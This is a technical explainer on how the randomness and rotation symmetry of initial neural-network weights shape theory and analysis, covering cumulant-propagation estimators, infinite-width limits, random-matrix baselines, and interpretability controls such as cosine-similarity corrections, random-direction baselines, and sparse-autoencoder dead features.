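If a network of width n has independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance 2/n, the inputs to its first-layer units can be calculated by holding the weights fixed and drawing random inputs x with n independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Unit i receives zᵢ = Σₖ Wᵢₖxₖ, which is exactly Gaussian with a variance close to 2.

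The covariance between units i and j is Σₖ WᵢₖWⱼₖ. Each product is about 2/n in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the products mostly cancel and their sum is only about √n × 2/n = 2/√n in size. This makes the correlation about 1/√n, or 0.06 for n = 256. If all the products had the same sign, the correlation would be about 0.64 at any width.

ReLU removes the negative values, so the first layer's outputs aren't Gaussian. But each unit in the next layer sums n of these outputs with random weights, and by the central limit theorem the sum is nearly Gaussian. The first cumulant is the mean, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian, so their size measures how far the sum is from Gaussian. Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by w multiplies its r-th cumulant by wʳ. A unit's third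 cumulant is therefore a sum of n terms of size n^(−3/2) with random signs, which is about 1/n. Its fourth cumulant is a sum of n terms of size 1/n², and it is also about 1/n because the factors w⁴ are all positive and the terms don't cancel.

This calculation is approximate because the first layer's outputs are slightly correlated. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves the same orders of magnitude for networks of any fixed depth with polynomial activations. The approximate calculation relies on the weights being independent and having random signs, not on rotation symmetry, so it also works for starting weights drawn from a uniform distribution.

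### Averages over networks and averages over inputs

Gaussian-process theory fixes a few inputs and averages over random networks. In a network with one hidden layer of n units, the output f(x) is the sum of the units' contributions, which are independent before training. As n grows, the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian across networks. Their mean is zero, so the kernel K(x, x′), the average of f(x)f(x′) over random weights, determines the whole distribution of initial functions.

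Symmetry can't replace independence here. Suppose we multiply all the output weights of each network by a single random factor, either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The weight distribution is still rotation-invariant, but the output across networks is now a mixture of two Gaussians, and its kurtosis is 4.9 however wide the networks are. Training also makes weights dependent, and *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (Ferko, Frank and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that dependent weights can keep the outputs non-Gaussian even at infinite width.

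An average over networks is also a poor estimate for any one of them. In the ReLU network above, the average input to a second-layer unit over both weights and inputs is zero. In a single fixed network, the positive mean of the ReLU outputs typically shifts that average by about 0.8, up or down depending on the unit, so calculating the shift requires the actual weights. Wu and colleagues follow physics in calling an average over the weights "annealed" and an average with the weights fixed "quenched". Their method computes quenched averages and uses the randomness of the weights only to decide which terms are small enough to leave out.

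### Symmetry of the initial outputs

Rotating a network's outputs leaves the distribution of initial functions exactly unchanged, at any width. The outputs are f(x) = Wg(x), where g(x) holds the activations of the last hidden layer and W is Gaussian. Rotating the outputs by R replaces W with RW, which is equally likely. In *Symmetry-via-Duality*, Maiti, Stoner and Halverson (2021) derived this and related symmetries from the weights' distribution alone, then tested whether output symmetry affects training.

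One experiment used ReLU networks with 50 hidden units, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. Giving the weights leading to k of the ten outputs a mean of μ instead of zero broke the symmetry. The experiment covered five values of k from 0 to 10 and values of μ up to 0.2, with 20 runs for each combination. Accuracy was highest when the symmetry was intact and fell as k and μ increased.

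A second experiment suggests that the advantage came from starting with outputs close to the targets, not from the symmetry itself. Maiti and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the correct class had a target of 0 and the other nine had targets of 1, and gave the weights of all ten outputs a mean of μ. Accuracy now improved until μ reached about 0.02 to 0.04, then declined. The hidden units' average activation was between 0.5 and 1, so the average initial output was between 25μ and 50μ. At the best values of μ, this is close to 1, the target for nine of the ten outputs. With ordinary labels, nine targets are 0, so symmetric outputs, which average zero, start close to most of them.

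Ferko and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a distribution is symmetric with a quantity they call the breaking function. Let p be the density of the weights, and let ξ be the velocity at which a transformation moves them. The breaking function is

B = Σₐ ξₐ ∂ₐ log p + Σₐ ∂ₐξₐ.

The first sum measures how the density changes along the movement, and the second measures whether the movement expands or compresses volumes. If B is zero everywhere and the distribution has no edges, the transformation leaves the distribution unchanged. For example, suppose two output weights (w₁, w₂) are Gaussian with variance s² and means μ and 0. A rotation moves them with velocity (−w₂, w₁), which gives B = −μw₂/s². B is therefore zero everywhere when μ = 0, and its size grows in proportion to μ, the quantity that Maiti and colleagues varied.

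### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues, who work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), want the average output of a given random network over Gaussian inputs. The usual method is to run many sampled inputs through the network and average the results. Cumulant propagation instead carries a description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer, without running any input:

1. **Start with the inputs.** Their means are 0, their covariance matrix is the identity, and all higher cumulants are 0.
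2. **Pass through a weight matrix.** If the activations have mean m and covariance matrix C, multiplying them by W gives mean Wm and covariance WCWᵀ. A cumulant of order r is multiplied by W once for each of its r indices. This step is exact for the cumulants it tracks.
3. **Pass through the activation function.** The cumulants of the outputs depend on all the cumulants of the inputs, so the algorithm uses an approximation.
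4. **Repeat for every layer**, and read off the mean of the final outputs.

The approximation in step 3 starts from a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. The first few are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For a ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1).

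Each unit gets its own expansion, based on its own mean and variance.

If the inputs zᵢ and zⱼ are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, the covariance of the outputs is a series in powers of c:

Cov[φ(zᵢ), φ(zⱼ)] = Σₖ aₖbₖcᵏ/k!, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where φ is the activation function and aₖ and bₖ are the two units' Hermite coefficients. For two of the ReLU units above with c = 0.0625, the first term is 0.0156 and the second 0.0003, and the later ones are negligible. Keeping only the first term leaves out about 2 percent of the covariance, and the omitted share shrinks as the network gets wider.

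This fails when i and j are the same unit, because c is then the unit's variance, which doesn't shrink with width. The first term gives 0.25 for the variance of the ReLU output, but the true value is 0.34. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated indices separately. They expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. This lets them compute what they call power cumulants, such as the mean of φ(zᵢ)² or the covariance of φ(zᵢ)² with φ(zⱼ), and from these they recover the ordinary cumulants with repeated indices. For means and variances, this means computing a one-dimensional integral for each unit, which is exact when the unit's input is Gaussian.

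The user chooses a maximum order K, and the algorithm drops almost all cumulants above it. The average square of an order-r cumulant is about n^(1−r), or about n^(2−r) when every index appears an even number of times. Dropping an ordinary cumulant of order K + 1 therefore causes a squared error of about 1/n^K, and dropping one with paired indices causes a squared error n times larger. When K is odd, some cumulants of order K + 1 have paired indices, so the algorithm also tracks one number that sums over them. For K = 1, this number is the total variance of the layer.

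Wu and colleagues tested both adjustments by removing them. In networks with four hidden layers, the error then stopped falling as the width increased, whereas with the adjustments it fell as 1/n^K.

### Accuracy and speed

Sampling with N inputs has a mean squared error of 1/N when divided by the variance of a single output. By the same measure, cumulant propagation with K = 3 has an error of about 1/n³. For n = 256, sampling would need about 17 million inputs to match this, ignoring constants and the effect of depth.

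Higher orders also require more computation, since a layer has n^K cumulants of order K. The basic algorithm needs about n^(K+1) operations per layer, and in the theoretical analysis it only matches sampling. For K ≥ 3, a faster version stores these cumulants in factored form, which reduces the number of operations by a factor of n without changing the answer. To reach a mean squared error of ε², the faster version takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activations, a fixed depth and an ε² no larger than about 1/n².

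The experiments used ReLU networks, with up to 2³⁴ sampled inputs to establish the correct answers. At width 256, the faster versions compared with sampling as follows for the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. GELU and tanh networks gave results similar to those of ReLU networks. The tanh networks needed random biases, because without them the sign symmetry of tanh makes every average output zero and the problem trivial.

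Cumulant propagation's main weakness is that it becomes less accurate in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would therefore multiply the error by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4, while the relative error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, raising K can even make the estimate worse. The advantage over sampling is also smaller in running time than in operation counts, partly because the researchers haven't optimized their code, but cumulant propagation was still faster in networks with two hidden layers.

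### Rare events

Small deviations from a Gaussian matter most in the tails. If a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 has a third cumulant of 0.01, its probability of exceeding 2 is about 1 percent higher than a Gaussian's, but its probability of exceeding 5 is about 21 percent higher.

To test estimates of rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU in a network of width 256 with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with sampling 5,695 inputs, which took about the same number of operations. Sampling is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695 because it usually finds no cases. At probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent. It remained more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities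 were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the final input by sampling, then assumed that the input was Gaussian. Another also estimated the third cumulant by sampling. The second did better, and cumulant propagation did better still, so the third cumulant matters for these probabilities and sampling estimates it less accurately than cumulant propagation does.

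### Why training breaks the approximation

Cumulant propagation uses the actual weights, so it can detect that training has made two units strongly correlated. But the terms it leaves out may no longer be small. A typical correlation of 0.06 at n = 256 contributes about 0.0002 when cubed. If training raises the correlation to 0.5, its cube is 0.125, about 500 times larger. The size of each term also depends on its coefficient. The cubic coefficient is zero for the two ReLU units above, but the other omitted terms grow, and keeping only the first term now misses 14 percent of the covariance instead of 2 percent. Outlier dimensions and massive activations are more extreme cases, because their values are too large to treat as small corrections to a Gaussian.

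Training can also combine many weak correlations into a strong effect. Suppose each of 256 units contains independent noise of variance 1 plus ±0.0625t, where t is a shared signal of variance 1 and each unit's sign is random. Any two units then have a covariance of only about ±0.004. If a later unit adds them up with random weights of ±1/16, the coefficient of t in the sum is typically about 0.06 in size. If training matches the signs of the weights to the signs of the signal, the coefficient is 256 × 0.0625/16 = 1. The signal's contribution to the sum's third cumulant is then 16³, or about 4,000, times larger than in the typical random case. If t is usually near zero but occasionally very large, this sum is far from Gaussian.

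In a post about its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC writes that "our methods rely on the networks being randomly initialized". In a trained network, ARC explains, particular higher-order deviations can become much more important, so the algorithm would have to track them. ARC's earlier post *Competing with sampling* (2025) discusses a case where the first layer has random weights and gradient descent trains only the second. Even here, ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work, because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones.

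Low-order methods can still be useful for some trained networks. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who trained small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits using only estimated means and covariances, with separate input statistics for each class. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used their K = 2 estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, which worked slightly less efficiently than SGD. They suggest this may be due to the lack of guarantees for partly trained networks. Another possible cause is that their estimates are biased in a consistent direction, while the random errors of SGD tend to average out over many steps.

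### Separating structure from randomness

Wu and colleagues propose treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to reduce the loss, and a random part. The shared-signal example shows why this could help. Once t is known, the remaining noise is independent across the 256 units, so its sum is nearly Gaussian again. An estimator that modeled t separately could handle it exactly and use the Gaussian approximation for everything else.

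The difficulty is finding the structure. ARC plans to give the estimator "advice" that identifies which deviations to track, and to update this advice at every gradient step. The advice could be a more structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC acknowledges that this doesn't quite work as stated, because a network might first compute a one-way function of its weights, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. The useful structure could then be in the function's output, and a description of the weights themselves would miss it.

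ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on the network with a trained second layer. The advice would consist of arrays of Hermite coefficients, which ARC believes it could learn alongside SGD. The cumulants of the output are infinite sums of products of these arrays. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, brute force can approximate the sums in the time available. ARC was still working on a more efficient method for more realistic widths.

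In June 2026, ARC again said its goal was to detect structure as training adds it and convert it into advice. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes a similar division, in which random networks need no explanation and structured ones need their structure explained.

Trained networks remain the harder problem. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve its estimators for random networks only. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The contest networks have a width of 256 and a depth of 32, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey from August 2026. If the conjectured scaling holds at that depth, raising K by one reduces the error by a factor of only about 8 but multiplies the computation by about 256, so even the random case is difficult.

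### Infinite-width limits in which features stay fixed or move

Another way to keep the random-weight assumption is to study networks whose weights barely move during training. Consider a one-hidden-layer network with output f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where the starting weights are of order 1. If every wᵢ moves by about 1/√n in a helpful direction, each unit changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and all n units together change it by about 1. With 10,000 units, the network can learn a very different function while each unit's weights change by only about 1 percent.

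In the limit of infinite width, the network's output is linear in the changes to its weights throughout training. The neural tangent kernel then determines how the network learns. Its value for inputs x and x′ is the dot product of the output's gradients at x and x′ with respect to the weights, computed at the starting weights. The kernel is a sum over many independent units, so its random fluctuations disappear as the width grows. For squared error and small gradient steps, the trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a standard method with an exact solution.

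*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of this simplicity. The hidden activations for any given input hardly change during training, so the network doesn't learn new features. The theory also often overestimates how many training examples real networks need.

Scaling the sum by 1/n instead of 1/√n leads to a different limit. Moving each unit by 1/√n now changes the output by only about 1/√n, so each unit must move by about 1 to change the output by 1. Features therefore change even at infinite width, and the distribution of the hidden weights shifts toward directions that matter for the task.

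Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network of 200 ReLU units to imitate one with three units. They trained the same architecture twice, changing only a constant that multiplies the output. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the hidden weights barely moved. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units.

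When features move, the weights lose the rotation symmetry of their starting distribution, but the network can still be tractable. In the wide networks with one hidden layer that Sirignano and Spiliopoulos studied, the units are independent in the infinite-width limit, so following the distribution of a single unit is enough. Cumulant propagation can fail even when the features are fixed. In ARC's two-layer problem, the hidden features don't change, but the trained output weights can combine them in a way that makes high-order cumulants large.

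Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear in the weights. The symmetries of random initialization don't help much there, because the kernel depends on the starting weights, which have already been trained.

### Random matrices as a baseline

Random-matrix theory also describes an untrained layer through the singular values and singular vectors of its weight matrix W. If W is large and its entries are independent with equal variance, the Marčenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values. If the entries are also Gaussian, the distribution of W is rotation-invariant, so the singular vectors point in uniformly random directions. Departures from either pattern after training are evidence of learned structure.

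Toledo-Marin, Maiti and colleagues (*Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs*, 2025) applied this baseline to restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a probability distribution over binary data using a layer of visible units, a layer of hidden units and a weight matrix between them. The visible units were the 784 pixels of handwritten digits. With 500 hidden units and the usual starting standard deviation of 0.01, the law places nearly all singular values between 0.06 and 0.50. After training, they consistently found a gap in the singular values between 33 and 35, which they couldn't explain. The values on either side of the gap are far above the random range.

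To test the singular vectors separately, they applied random rotations to U and V while keeping the singular values fixed. This hardly changed the distribution of the weight matrix's entries in an untrained machine, but it did in trained machines of all four sizes they tried. The difference must therefore come from how the singular vectors line up with individual units. This alignment is expected for the visible units, since each one represents a particular pixel.

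Earlier work had found that training aligns the leading singular vectors with the principal components of the data, the directions in which the data varies most. Toledo-Marin and colleagues rotated some of the singular vectors in a trained machine and used it to generate images. Rotating the leading vectors changed the whole image, while rotating the others had only local effects.

A large singular value can come from a learned direction spread over many units or from a single row of W that training has greatly enlarged. An outlier dimension could have the second effect. The left singular vector distinguishes the two cases, because when a single row is responsible, the vector lies almost entirely along that row's axis.

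A trained network can look much more like an untrained one on random inputs than it does on real data. When Toledo-Marin and colleagues projected random binary vectors onto the singular vectors, the results were close to Gaussian in both untrained and trained machines. Each projection adds up hundreds of independent random bits, so the central limit theorem can apply even when the weights are no longer random. The trained machines' own variables were generally not close to Gaussian.

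## Activation analyses that assume isotropy or arbitrary axes

Many methods analyze a model's activations without using its weights. They compare activations, remove a direction from them or split them into features. Some assume that the activations are isotropic, with the same spread in every direction and no preferred mean direction. Others assume that the native axes are arbitrary.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If every activation vector has a large component along one random direction, the activations aren't isotropic, but no native axis stands out. If each coordinate carries its own feature and the features have equal variance, the activations have the same spread in every direction even though the axes aren't arbitrary.

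### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose two vectors each have 1,000 coordinates, where one coordinate equals 50 in both and the other 999 are independent standard Gaussians. The shared coordinate adds 2,500 to the dot product, and the others add about 0, give or take 32. Each vector has a squared length of about 2,500 + 999 = 3,499, so the similarity is about 2,500/3,499, or 0.71. Without the large coordinate, it would be about 0, give or take 0.03.

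Rotating both vectors changes neither their lengths nor their dot product, so the similarity would be 0.71 even if the large component pointed in an arbitrary direction. But which correction works can depend on the axes. If the coordinate always equals 50, subtracting the average vector removes it. If it equals 50 at half the tokens and −50 at the rest, its average is already zero, so subtracting the average leaves it unchanged, and the similarity is 0.71 or −0.71 depending on whether the signs agree. Standardizing, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, shrinks this coordinate to ±1.

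Standardizing works here because the large component lies on a native axis. If it were spread evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, each coordinate would have a variance of about 3.5, so standardizing would divide them all by the same number and leave the similarity unchanged. Whitening, a linear map that gives the activations equal variance in every direction, would work in both cases.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four early language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. They split the average similarity of random token pairs into a contribution from each coordinate. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and one coordinate contributed 99.6 percent of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.89, and three coordinates contributed 97 percent. Removing one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT almost completely changed which pairs looked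 similar.

These coordinates mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions, so cosine similarity there mainly reflected something the model barely used. (Removing massive activations earlier in a network, by contrast, can make the model collapse.)

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections by how well the corrected similarities matched human ratings of word pairs:

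- **Standardizing** worked best, with improvements everywhere except in the early layers of BERT.
- **Subtracting the average vector** helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary a lot.
- **Removing the top seven principal components** as well as the average was generally effective, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.
- **Comparing ranks instead of values** helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing.

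Earlier studies concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning. After correction, those layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones did, so the apparent loss came from the similarity measure.

In some newer models, a single coordinate also holds much of the residual stream's variance. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that coordinate 458 holds 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and coordinate 788 holds 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, while no coordinate in OLMo-3-7B holds more than 1.4 percent. In Qwen, two directions meant to capture different moral concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.90.

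The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components, estimates how many directions the activations effectively use. Standardizing raised it from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama and from 43 to 94 in OLMo. Qwen's largest coordinate holds only 59 percent of the variance, but the ratio can still be 1.0 if several large coordinates rise and fall together, as massive activations typically do, because they then form a single direction.

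Correcting activations for anisotropy doesn't always solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares raw model activations with SAE features for matching terms across sources such as knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics. The corrections it tests include removing principal components, standardizing and whitening. Whitening closed the gap between raw activations and SAE features on the knowledge graphs, but no correction brought raw activations close to SAE features on two mathematical libraries.

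### Random directions as controls

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from activations. Researchers often test the direction a probe finds by removing that direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Steering adds a direction instead. Both experiments need a control, usually a uniformly random direction, because changing an activation in any direction may have some effect.

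In d dimensions, a uniformly random direction accounts for 1/d of the variance on average, however unevenly the variance is distributed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1. A uniformly random direction has a variance of about 2, or 0.1 percent of the total. A direction drawn from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance has a variance of about 50, or 2.5 percent of the total. In general, a direction drawn this way accounts for roughly 1/R of the variance, where R is the participation ratio (39 in this example).

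Beating a uniformly random control may therefore show only that a direction has high variance. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions held 1.6 to 4.8 percent of the variance, while the random ones averaged 0.05 to 0.26 percent. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66 percent on average. The typical effect was about 2,550 times that of removing a random direction, but removing a direction with so little variance could hardly have had much effect.

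In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a random subspace had only 0.7 percent of the effect of removing the subspace under study. But a random k-dimensional subspace captures only about k/d of the squared length of d-dimensional activations, so the comparison can't distinguish the subspace under study from any other that the model uses heavily. The paper acknowledges this limitation and names the missing control, a random subspace that captures as much of the activations' squared length.

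The choice of control can greatly change how specific an effect appears. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a steering vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. They adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They then compared the vector with 320 random directions of each of three kinds:

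| Direction | Effect on the target behaviour | Typical size of cosine with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0.01 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0.34 |
| Recomputed with the signs of the example pairs randomly flipped | 4.12 | 0.58 |
| The steering vector | 4.23 | 1 |

The effect shown for the random directions is the 95th percentile. The steering vector had a larger effect than every direction of the first two kinds, but its margin over the principal-component directions was much smaller. Four of the sign-flipped directions had a larger effect than the steering vector.

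The steering vector may still be better than a random one, because all four of those directions had a cosine above 0.80 with it and so were partly copies of it. A control that resembles the activations more closely can also resemble the direction under test, which is why Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines. Their comparison of effects covers one behaviour in one layer of one model.

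Cosines between directions also need a suitable baseline. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts the cosine between a text vector and an image vector as above chance if it exceeds 2/√d, or about 0.03. This threshold suits uniformly random directions. But Reblitz-Richardson found that cosines between covariance-matched directions in Qwen2.5-7B had a 95th percentile of 0.995, so two unrelated directions in a similar model could easily exceed 0.03.

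Covariance matching also resolved a puzzle about SAEs. Replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction had changed the predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a uniformly random direction. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead moved the activation along the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors. The effect was then generally close to that of the SAE's error, although the agreement varied by layer. Differences between real activations gave similar results, which suggests that covariance accounted for most of the effect.

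Uniformly random directions may disrupt a model more than learned directions do, because they take activations outside their normal range. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of suppressing personal information, considers this possibility and adds a control that uses the directions of other features from the same SAE.

Covariance matching fails when one coordinate holds most of the variance. Nearly all covariance-matched directions then point along that coordinate, so the test can no longer identify an unusual direction. Reblitz-Richardson standardizes the coordinates first, using activations from comparable tokens and leaving out attention sinks.

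Standardizing didn't help at the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse a request. There, directions known to be related to morality overlapped less with the moral subspace (0.40 to 0.47) than the 95th percentile of random directions did (0.56). No coordinate was an outlier, and standardizing lowered that percentile only to 0.52. The test failed because the activations were not isotropic. They effectively used only about 15 directions, so any direction drawn from them would overlap substantially with a three-dimensional subspace.

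Standardizing activations before training a probe can make the probe's direction a poor choice for interventions. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 50 and 1, and a probe trained on the standardized values gives them equal weight. In the original coordinates its weights are 1/50 and 1, so removing the probe's direction removes almost nothing from the first coordinate. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found such a case in a Mamba model trained to track whether a count is odd or even. The probe's direction held no more variance than a random one, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percent.

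Even a direction with high variance may not be the only one that carries the information. After Jiang removed the original direction, newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Removing directions repeatedly, until no linear probe did better than chance, reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 percent. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension reduced it by less than 3 percent, but these were not matched for variance, so part of the difference could come from how much of the activation was removed.

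### SAE features that never activate

Much of an SAE's dictionary can consist of dead features, which never activate on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, May 2026) traces many dead features to the mean of the activations. With the same SAE settings, almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

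Each feature has a weight vector w that starts in a random direction. With all biases at zero, its input for an activation x is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation. The term w·μ is the same for every input. If it is very negative, the feature's input never rises above zero, ReLU always outputs zero, and the feature gets no gradient that could move its weights.

A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. If μ is large, it keeps the same few features for every input, those whose weights are most closely aligned with μ. Other features can then be dead even though their pre-activations are often positive.

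The fraction of dead features depends on γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. For random starting weights and Gaussian variation, the fractions are approximately

- Φ(−C/γ) with ReLU, and
- Φ(t − C/γ) with TopK,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. C is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 activations, and t is about 2.42 when the SAE keeps 64 of 8,192 features. The TopK formula is accurate only for γ above about 3.

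The same ratio determines the average cosine similarity of two activations, which is about γ²/(1 + γ²) when the variation is spread over many directions.

| γ | Dead with ReLU | Dead with TopK | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 34% | 98% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 42% | 99% | 0.998 |

The vectors in the earlier cosine example have a γ of only 1.6, which raises the cosine similarity of unrelated vectors to 0.71 but leaves less than half a percent of ReLU features dead.

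Rotating the activations doesn't change γ, so a large mean would cause the same number of dead features if it were spread over all coordinates. The large means that Simon, Adams and Zou observed came from a few coordinates with high, nearly constant values. Across 454 model-layer combinations, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features dead under ReLU and 0.89 with the share dead under TopK.

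Training can revive dead features, but slowly. Features that TopK excludes recover as the selected features shrink. Features whose inputs are always negative recover only once the SAE's learned bias cancels the mean. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent were still dead after two million steps. An extra loss term that trains dead features helped at moderate γ but much less at high γ.

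Starting the bias at the center of the activations removes the problem before training. Centering reduced dead features at the start of training from 83 percent to almost none on the protein model ESM3, and from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3. It also improved the features that were already alive. On ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 features captured 73.

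In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99 percent of the variance. TopK could select only features aligned with those few directions, and 73 percent of features were still dead at the start of training after centering, but none were after whitening. For every language model in the study, some settings gave no dead features even without centering or whitening, so these corrections matter most for biological and vision models.

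### SAEs trained on untrained networks

An untrained model seems a natural control for the claim that an SAE finds understandable features in a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature was active.

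The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially for larger models. The scores fell to about chance when every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. With ordinary embeddings, even a random network produces a recognizable vector each time the word "cat" appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for "cat" that is easy to describe.

Each feature in a random model, however, tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features would. The score does not distinguish features produced by training because it measures only how easy a feature is to describe.

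An untrained network's performance reflects what the architecture and the data produce without learning, so it is not a zero baseline and sometimes exceeds the trained model's. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that untrained models scored 9 to 10 percentage points higher than pretrained ones on one benchmark of brain recordings, though pretraining helped on another dataset.

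Training also changes several properties at once, including a weight matrix's singular values and singular vectors. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) separates these changes in image models by using intermediate controls. For example, one control gives random weights the trained singular values, and another keeps the trained singular vectors but makes the singular values equal.

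Another kind of control keeps the trained model but makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept each feature's output direction close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This SAE explained 79 percent of the variance in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary SAE, and did about as well when used to edit facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

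Here, too, the best random control depended on its purpose. Matching the activations' covariance raised the explained variance from 43 to 57 percent when the output directions were fixed, but lowered it from 48 to 11 percent when the input directions were fixed. This is probably because covariance-matched output directions can reconstruct the largest components, while covariance-matched input directions all read those same components and miss the rest.

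A more specific causal test distinguishes trained SAEs more clearly from SAEs with fixed random output directions. The test is to control a known circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence by changing only a few features. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the SAEs with random directions did markedly worse.

### Similarity measures that ignore rotation

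Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by their responses to the same inputs. It computes the distance between every pair of responses within each system, then correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating one system's coordinates preserves every distance, so it can't change the result.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is also unaffected. Let X and Y hold the two systems' responses, with one row per input, one column per unit and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

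‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Replacing X with XQ, for any rotation Q, leaves all three norms unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which introduced CKA for comparing networks, treats this as a desirable property, because training from Gaussian starting weights by gradient descent has the same symmetry.

That argument no longer holds for a model trained with Adam. Two models whose coordinates differ only by a rotation score perfectly on both measures, even if none of their individual axes match. De Varda and colleagues point out that such measures therefore can't detect the part of the agreement that lies in the axes. A high score is still valid evidence that two models have the same geometry, but not that their individual units correspond.

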